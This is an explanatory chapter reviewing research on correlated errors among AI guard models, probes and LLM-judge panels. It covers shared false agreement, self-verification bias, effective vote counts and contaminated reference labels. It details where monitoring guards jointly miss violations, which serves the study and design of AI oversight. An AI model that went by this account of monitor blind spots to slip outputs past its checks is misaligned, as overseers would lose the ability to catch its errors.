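*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured these quantities on 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets: simple facts, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, conclusions drawn from a short text, answers to questions about a passage, and statements about whether a film review is positive. The paper compared every pair of models on each dataset they had in common, for a total of 498 comparisons.

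To get each model's verdict on a claim, the researchers asked it "Is this claim true?" and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also fitted two types of probe to the model's activations. A logistic probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to separate true claims from false ones. A mass-mean probe takes its weights from the difference between the average activations for true and false claims.

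They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim, and report it as a share of all false claims. For the models' text answers it was 30.2%, but largely because the models said yes too readily. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the text answers accepted as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for probes. The formula splits these totals:

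| | Overlap expected from independent errors | Overlap due to correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first column. The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors overall. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the text answers, with an average ρ of 0.28 against 0.25.

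The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them on labelled claims but gave the models no examples before asking for a text answer. The gain also varied by type of question. Probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on the questions about misconceptions, but they made no difference on the simple facts, and the mass-mean probes did slightly worse on the questions about passages.

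This is compatible with Anthropic's experience, in which a probe and a text classifier worked much better together than either did alone. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers, whereas Anthropic combined one of each.

Checking where two probes disagreed caught only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, because the weaker probe made the same mistake in the other 60%.

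### A guard from another family

Pairing models from different families did make their errors less correlated, but it hardly changed how many false claims both accepted:

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

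An imbalance in the sample explains part of the difference between within-family and cross-family pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, so these models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the difference in correlation shrank but remained. With mass-mean probes, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.30 across them, and false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% both within and across families.

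According to the formula, independent errors alone would lead both models to accept about 5% of false claims in the mass-mean comparison, and switching families can't reduce that. Switching reduced only the overlap due to correlation, from 4.9% to 3.8%. That reduction is small compared with the differences between pairs of models, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. It also disappeared when only models of similar size were compared.

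Choosing the pair of models with the least correlated errors can lead to more false agreement. On the simple facts, that pair had a false agreement of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the questions about passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the smaller overlap. Datasets with less correlated errors can also have more false agreement. Mass-mean errors were most correlated on film reviews, where ρ was 0.43 and false agreement was 6.1%. On the questions about passages, ρ was 0.23 and false agreement was 11.4%.

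The model family may still matter. These probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of false claims, and at that error rate much of the overlap would occur even if the models' errors were independent. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, correlation accounts for 1.7 of the 2.2 percentage points of errors that get through. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 in that example would stop nearly a quarter of the errors that pass at 0.36. A given drop in correlation therefore stops a larger share of these errors when the models are already accurate.

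Even then, the operator shouldn't accept a less accurate guard just to get one from another family. If the new guard were wrong on 8% of items instead of 5%, it would let through 2.9%, the same share as the more correlated guard it replaced. Keeping the original family and cutting the guard's error rate from 5% to 3% would reduce that share to 2.1%, slightly better than switching families.

### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

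However, accurate models may also be more alike in their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

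When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models can often choose the same one without having anything else in common.

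Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much various features of a pair of models add to this agreement. The accuracy row below is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
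| Both more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On the HELM leaderboard, which includes many commercial models, accuracy matters about six times as much as the developer. But on Hugging Face, where all the models are open, the developer and the architecture together matter more than accuracy. An operator choosing between leading commercial models is probably closer to the HELM case.

A guard from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

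These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, while ρ describes how often both are wrong, so the percentages can't be used as values of ρ in the formula. The two studies largely agree on the effect of the developer. Models from the same family make more similar errors, but models from different families also have many errors in common. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that some claims are hard for every model, for instance because they repeat a popular misconception. The students who wrote the missile programs also found the same parts of the problem difficult.

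If a guard's accuracy improves enough, it lets fewer errors through even when the guarded model shares all of its remaining errors, because of the upper bound on J. A guard that is wrong on 2% of items can let at most 2% through, which is less than the 2.2% let through by a guard with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.26.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and model against correct answers.

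### A claim and its opposite

An operator usually lacks the correct answers, so Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that finds some shared errors without them. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, in separate questions, and counts how often both models accept both claims. Because the two claims can't both be true, the models share at least one error in each of these cases.

One pair in the dataset of simple facts consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of them is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody has checked which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

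The paper illustrates this with 100 such pairs. Two models both accept the false statement in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true statement. The test counts these 6, which shows that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which the paper calls a shared flip. These answers are consistent, and no one without the correct answers could distinguish them from those of two models that got the question right.

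More data of the same kind can't close this gap. Suppose both models accept only the true statement in 80 of the remaining pairs. An observer without labels sees 84 pairs in which both models accept the same statement and reject its opposite, but can't tell which 4 are wrong. The observer would see the same answers if the other statement in any of these pairs were the true one. The answers are therefore compatible with any rate of false agreement from 6%, if the models are right in all 84 pairs, to 90%, if they are wrong in all of them. Gorbett and colleagues prove that these limits are the best possible. Narrowing them requires some assumption about which claims are true.

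How much false agreement the test finds depends heavily on how the models tend to answer. On the four datasets with suitable opposites, it found 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' text answers, mainly because the models said yes too often and so contradicted themselves. After the adjustment for this, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. The probes' training on both statements in each pair had taught them to answer consistently, even when they were wrong.

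A low result could therefore mean either that the models share few errors or that they are too consistent for the test to catch the errors they share. A high result is easier to act on, because every pair it counts contains a real shared error. On three of the datasets, the adjusted text answers agreed on a false claim in between 8% and 37% of the pairs where they agreed, and the test alone could establish between 2% and 11%.

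To use this test on the kettle message, an operator could ask both models whether "the customer wants a refund" is true and, separately, whether "the customer does not want a refund" is true. Pairing the first statement with "the customer wants a replacement" would be a mistake, because she might want either or neither, and then the test's guarantee fails. Even with a proper pair, two models that both take "make this right" to mean a refund will accept the first statement, reject the second and pass the test.

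### Finding the errors among the agreements

The test estimates the number of shared errors, but most of them remain among the claims that both models accept. Ranking those claims by how suspicious they are helps a person who has time to check only some of them. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of both models to do this. They also tried a much simpler score, the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. The table gives each method's AUROC for picking out the false claims.

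| Method | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on the other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The classifier works fairly well in a domain it was trained on. On the simple facts, a person who checked the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious would find 78% of the false ones. When the classifier was trained on the other four datasets instead, the same effort would find 38%. On the questions about misconceptions, 40% of the claims the transferred classifier ranked in the top 10% were false, barely more than the 36% expected in a random selection.

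Some transfers also failed badly, which the averages don't show. With mass-mean probes, the transferred classifier did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations. In one case its AUROC was 0.11, so a reviewer who followed its ranking would have spent their time on the claims most likely to be true.

An operator who has no labels for the task should probably use the probes' confidence. It needs no labels beyond those used to fit the probes, and it beat the transferred classifier with both types of probe.

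The classifier did slightly better when trained on the better single model's activations than on both models', so it found no sign of a shared error that appeared only in the combination. Logistic probes trained to recognise true claims did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the false claims that the mass-mean probes had accepted. As with the Codex programs, the best way to find mistakes shared by two weak checkers was to use a better checker.

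### Errors that the guarded model made itself

In all of these experiments on claims, both models judged sentences that neither had written. A live guard instead checks outputs that the guarded model produced, often with a plausible explanation attached. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated in that setting. Several other studies have measured how often a guard accepts a model's own mistakes, though mostly in mathematics, general knowledge and medical images.

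In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models solve problems from nine benchmarks, then check their own solutions, those of models from the same family and those of models from other families. Lu and colleagues measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families.

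Verifier gain depends on the solver's accuracy as well as the guard's, so this result is weaker support for using a guard from another developer than it looks. Take a guard that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right half the time, 76% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 26 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the same guard gains under 7 points. A strong model therefore has little to gain from checking its own solutions, while its average gain on other families includes weak solvers, which leave more room for improvement.

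Better problem-solvers accepted more wrong solutions than weaker ones when checking themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer when checking other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar models' solutions were in general, and found that guards accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even across families. Here too, the effect may partly reflect the solver's strength, since good solvers tend to converge on the same solutions.

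In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these effects more carefully. They collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six small models that process both images and text. Every model then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for some models accepting almost anything and some models' errors being harder to spot.

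All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors. The odds that a model accepted its own error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times the odds that it accepted a comparable error by another model. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the others' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. When the models checked only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

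Self-attribution bias can't explain this, since the authors' names were hidden and the context was fresh. A simpler explanation is that a model gives the answer it rates most plausible, so almost by definition it also rates its own errors as plausible. Jin and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing their earlier answers, and 79% of the time the model made the same error or a compatible one.

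So there is good evidence that an operator should use a different model as the guard, but much less about whether that model should come from a different developer. Jin and colleagues compared each model with the other five, not with related models, and Lu and colleagues' averages don't separate the effect of the developer from the effect of the solver's strength.

Hiding the output until the guard has formed its own view sometimes helps. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests a model writes after seeing faulty code catch significantly fewer faults than tests it writes independently. But the repeated errors on medical images show that hiding the output isn't enough when the guard has the same gap in its knowledge as the model it checks.

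Giving the guard a more specific question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer, work out what visible detail would distinguish the two, and then look for it without knowing which answer that detail would support. Using the same model throughout, this method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only answered the question again. Han reaches a similar recommendation from theory. Once a guard's errors are strongly correlated with the model's, more checks of the same kind help little, and the operator should change the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence.

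The strength of the guarded model matters too. In *Variation in Verification* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The stronger the model that wrote the answers, the smaller the share of its errors the guards caught. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because the share of errors caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The formula for the miss rate predicts this pattern when the guarded model improves and the correlation stays the same.

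When a model misses errors in its own work, the errors may simply be hard for any model to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find wrong steps in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but this need not reflect a reluctance to criticise itself. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors were apparently hard to find in general. Claude Sonnet 4, the third model in the comparison, marked nearly everything as correct, so it would have been a poor guard for either of the others despite coming from a different developer.

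The only dependable way to choose between two guards is to test both on errors from the model they will guard, which takes a lot of labelling. An operator would need 600 to 700 errors for each guard to distinguish a miss rate of 22% from one of 29% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). If the model is wrong on 10% of its outputs, people would have to label 6,000 to 7,000 outputs to find that many errors. Somewhat fewer may be enough if both guards judge the same errors, because they will often miss the same ones.

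## Nine judges that count as two

If a second guard misses many of the same violations as the first, an operator can add a third, or a ninth. If the guards' errors were independent, this would work extremely well, because a violation would have to get past each guard separately. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real panel falls short of that performance.

### The panel and the task

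The judges were nine language models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "the kettle arrived cracked" entails "the kettle is damaged", contradicts "the kettle arrived intact" and leaves open whether the customer wants a refund. A guard makes much the same decision when it checks whether a source supports a claim in a summary.

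A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. They were this high partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Kohli computed φ, the correlation between two judges' errors (written ρ in the previous section), for each of the 36 pairs of judges. It averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The three highest values came from pairs of judges from different developers, and the highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

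### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much from item to item as the panel's does. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose each of k judges is wrong with probability p, and every pair of judges has error correlation φ. One judge's error, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), and two judges' errors have covariance φp(1 − p). The average over the panel contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

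[k p(1 − p) + k(k − 1) φ p(1 − p)] / k² = p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For Kohli's panel this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring n above 2.6. Five such judges already count as 1.95.

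All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be right on about 29 of the 1,000 items and all be wrong on one item in 25,000.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On three other tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An operator needs labelled data to identify the best judge, but labels did little to improve the vote. The standard methods that gave stable results, such as weighting judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

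Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of people chose the "correct" label. In about half of the 51, the judges answered "contradiction" where people had not, so the models may define the word differently. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. The panel still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It counted as 1.99 votes on a test with known right answers, in which judges chose the better of two chatbot replies. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the count to 1.94.

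In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on Kohli's three tasks of this kind and still got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, had 1.68 effective votes. The paper also shows that the number depends on what one measures. When Li, Yu and Li compared the panel's split of votes with the split among the hundred people, the 32 judges came as close as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels would have.

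A panel can be useful even when its judges count as only a few votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The choice of members also matters. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that ranked 15th or lower. On each of their four datasets, at least one such swap raised the majority vote's accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strongest judges largely duplicated one another. Li and colleagues chose the swaps using the same items on which they measured the gains, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller.

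### Three rules for combining guards

An operator with several guards can stop an output if any guard flags it, stop it if most flag it, or ask a person whenever the guards disagree. Suppose nine guards each miss 10% of violations and flag 2% of acceptable outputs, and the person is always right. The table compares independent errors with errors that correlate at 0.391, Kohli's average. In the correlated case, all nine guards miss the same 4.2% of violations and flag the same 0.8% of acceptable outputs, and their errors on the remaining outputs are independent.

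| Rule | Miss rate, independent | Miss rate, shared | False alarm rate, independent | False alarm rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Stop if any guard objects | 1 in a billion | 4.2% | 17% | 11% |
| Stop if at least five object | 0.09% | 4.2% | under 0.001% | 0.8% |
| A person decides when they disagree | 1 in a billion | 4.2% | almost 0 | 0.8% |

If the guards' errors are independent, blocking an output when any guard objects almost eliminates misses but also blocks one acceptable output in six. When the guards share errors, they more often object to the same outputs, which reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate from almost zero to 4.2%. Under majority voting, shared errors increase both misses and false alarms. The third rule keeps both low, but the person would have to read about 10% of the acceptable outputs.

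All three rules have the same miss rate in the shared case because 4.2% of violations get past every guard. A voting rule uses only the votes, and when all nine guards pass a violation, the votes are the same as for a harmless output that all nine pass. The rule could stop the violation only by also stopping every other output that all nine pass. The miss rate therefore can't fall below the share of violations that all the guards miss, whatever the weights or the number of votes required. Adding a guard lowers this limit only if it catches some of those violations. Combining scores can work slightly better than combining votes, since several guards may each give a slightly raised score to an output that none of them would stop alone. Anthropic combined the scores of its probe and classifier in this way.

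Real errors don't divide neatly into those that all guards share and those that are independent. Some violations fool six guards out of nine, and then the choice of rule matters. Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63% of the time. A person who never erred could have reduced the errors from 280 to 29 by reviewing those 681, but that is two-thirds of the items. The remaining 29 errors are 9.1% of the unanimous answers, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

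(The judges were also all wrong on 22 other items, but they gave different wrong answers, so a person would have reviewed those.)

Asking for help only on close votes uses fewer resources but leaves more errors. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether 3,241 programs were correct. On the 16% of programs where the vote was 4–3, Shu ran a fifth of the program's tests and replaced one majority vote with the result. This raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. However, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors were on 4–3 votes, so even a perfect check on those would have left 370 errors.

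Shu's experiment also shows a limitation of the effective number of votes. When the test result replaced a randomly chosen judge, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the effective number stayed at about 2.6. Because it is averaged over all programs, it can stay nearly the same when a gain is concentrated in a few of them. Both versions of the panel were still less accurate than the best single judge (87.2%) and the partial tests alone (87.6%). The tests had an advantage, since they were part of the full test suite that defined the correct answers.

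### A judge of a different kind

An operator might add a guard that works differently to catch violations that every LLM judge misses. One candidate is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models could serve as this guard. They used Jev, from the earlier experiment on question wording, and Perplexity's Decider.

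The two decision models and three small LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made the same 5,003 decisions, which people had already made. Each was about whether, or how well, a text met one criterion. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice, essays by English learners and dialogues. The decision models were often about as accurate as the LLM judges, which cost at least 16 times as much to run.

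But the two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. Seven of the nine sets of texts mainly used graded criteria, and Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each, 84 in all. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these errors, or 96%. To estimate how often independent errors would match, the researchers counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and the same correct grade. By that estimate, 50% of the verdicts would have matched Jev's. The LLM judges also repeated 87% of Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 48%. Larger models from the same three vendors repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of Decider's.

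The overlap was smaller across all of Jev's errors, confident or not. The LLM judges repeated between 58% and 68% of them, depending on the set, which was 9 to 34 points more than expected. The confident errors matter most for a cascade, in which the decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an LLM judge. Both approaches give the same answer on the cases passed on, so if the decision model keeps a share s of the cases,

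accuracy of cascade − accuracy of LLM judge = s × (decision model's accuracy on kept cases − LLM judge's accuracy on kept cases)

If the two judges make the same mistakes on the kept cases, the bracket is close to zero. No cascade that started with Jev and passed cases to a small LLM judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test cases. When they chose it on separate cases in the main experiment, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. Cascades that started with Decider gained at most 1.7 points, mainly because Decider was already the best single judge on most sets. Still, on most sets a cascade could roughly match the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

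Voting didn't help either, as the median verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best judge in the comparison on any set. Jev and the three LLM judges were all wrong together on 17% to 32% of the graded decisions in six sets and on 64% in the essays, so any rule that picks one of their answers gets those decisions wrong too.

Rao and Callison-Burch offer several explanations that their data cannot separate. The judges may all apply the criteria too literally. The human raters may have followed conventions the judges were never given, because the raters had each benchmark's original instructions while the judges had the researchers' own versions of the criteria. The judges may also be biased against top grades. The human raters put 36% of the essay grades in the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there.

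Shared training is another possible cause of the overlap. The code used to train Decider labels artificial examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the LLM judges, and Jev's training data are secret. The human raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors for which several people had graded the text, so some of these may not be clear errors. Their disagreement can't account for all of the overlap. In a separate sample of 12 confident errors on health advice, the physicians had been unanimous on 11, but the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, where about 10 would be expected.

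The remedy depends on the cause. If the judges lack a convention, the operator can write it into the prompt, while a bias from shared training would require a differently trained guard. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges an example essay for each grade, which would help distinguish the two causes, but they have not yet tried it.

### Reference sets with the same blind spot

Every measurement so far compares guards with a reference set of labels that someone has accepted as correct. In Kohli's experiment, doubtful labels could make the judges seem to share more errors than they do. But if the people or models that produced the labels have the same biases as the guards, the shared errors disappear from the results.

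Suppose a set of outputs contains 1,000 violations and a guard misses 100 of them. The labellers also overlook 60 of those 100, perhaps because the outputs refer to an illness without naming it. The labels then show 940 violations, of which the guard misses 40, so its miss rate appears to be 4.3% instead of 10%. A second guard with the same blind spot would look just as good. If a better guard caught the 60, they would be counted as false alarms.

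This can easily happen when people review labels that a model has suggested. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers mark the themes in 200 passages from conversations about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each passage, and the majority decided. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The task was subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for clearer conditions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that such errors compound when developers use the labels to train or calibrate another judge. It recommends that people first write down what a good answer must contain, and that the model only match answers against their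 list.

A consensus of several models doesn't remove the problem. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four OpenAI models to find the step where an agent went wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either did with GPT-5.5 or o3. The paper concludes that the four judges represented two lineages with different biases, so a consensus label would depend on how many judges came from each.

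Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tried to measure this contamination. In the paper's model, each judge's score is the sum of the output's true quality, an error common to all judges, and the judge's own noise. A reference set's score is the sum of the true quality, its own noise, and a fraction λ of the judges' common error, with λ = 0 for a clean reference set.

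Let T be the variance of true quality, C the variance of the judges' common error, and λ the fraction of that error that also appears in the reference set. Two judges' scores then have covariance T + C, and a judge's score has covariance T + λC with the reference set. The usual method assumes λ = 0 and takes the difference between the two covariances as C, but that difference is (1 − λ)C. If C is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the estimate of C is 0.4. If λ is 1, the estimate is 0 whatever the value of C.

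Sunkavalli's solution uses two reference sets, either of which may be contaminated. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between a judge and each reference set, and P the covariance between the two sets. Then

T = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

and the contamination of each set follows from T. With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.6 in the example above, K is 1.5, M₁ is 1.1, M₂ is 1.3 and P is 1.06, and the formula returns the correct value of 1. In simulations, a method that trusted one contaminated set estimated the second set's error correlation with the judges as −0.002 when it was really 0.5. Sunkavalli's method estimated 0.501.

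The simulations followed the model's assumptions, but the real judges tested so far have not. Sunkavalli included a test of whether all judges respond equally to true quality and to the common error. Both real panels he tried failed it: three people who rated stories, and six language models from six providers. He acknowledges that nobody has yet validly applied the method to a real panel. When he ran it on the six models despite the failed test, it estimated their correlation with a clean reference set at 0.887 and with a contaminated one at 1.026, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

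Even a panel that passed could mislead an operator, because the method can't detect some biases that affect every judge, such as one caused by a shared prompt. It also can't measure contamination if both the judges and the reference sets use grades such as 1 to 5. An operator therefore has to prevent contamination when creating the labels. People can label outputs before they see any model's verdict, or the operator can build test items with known correct answers, as Zhu did with the science checklists.
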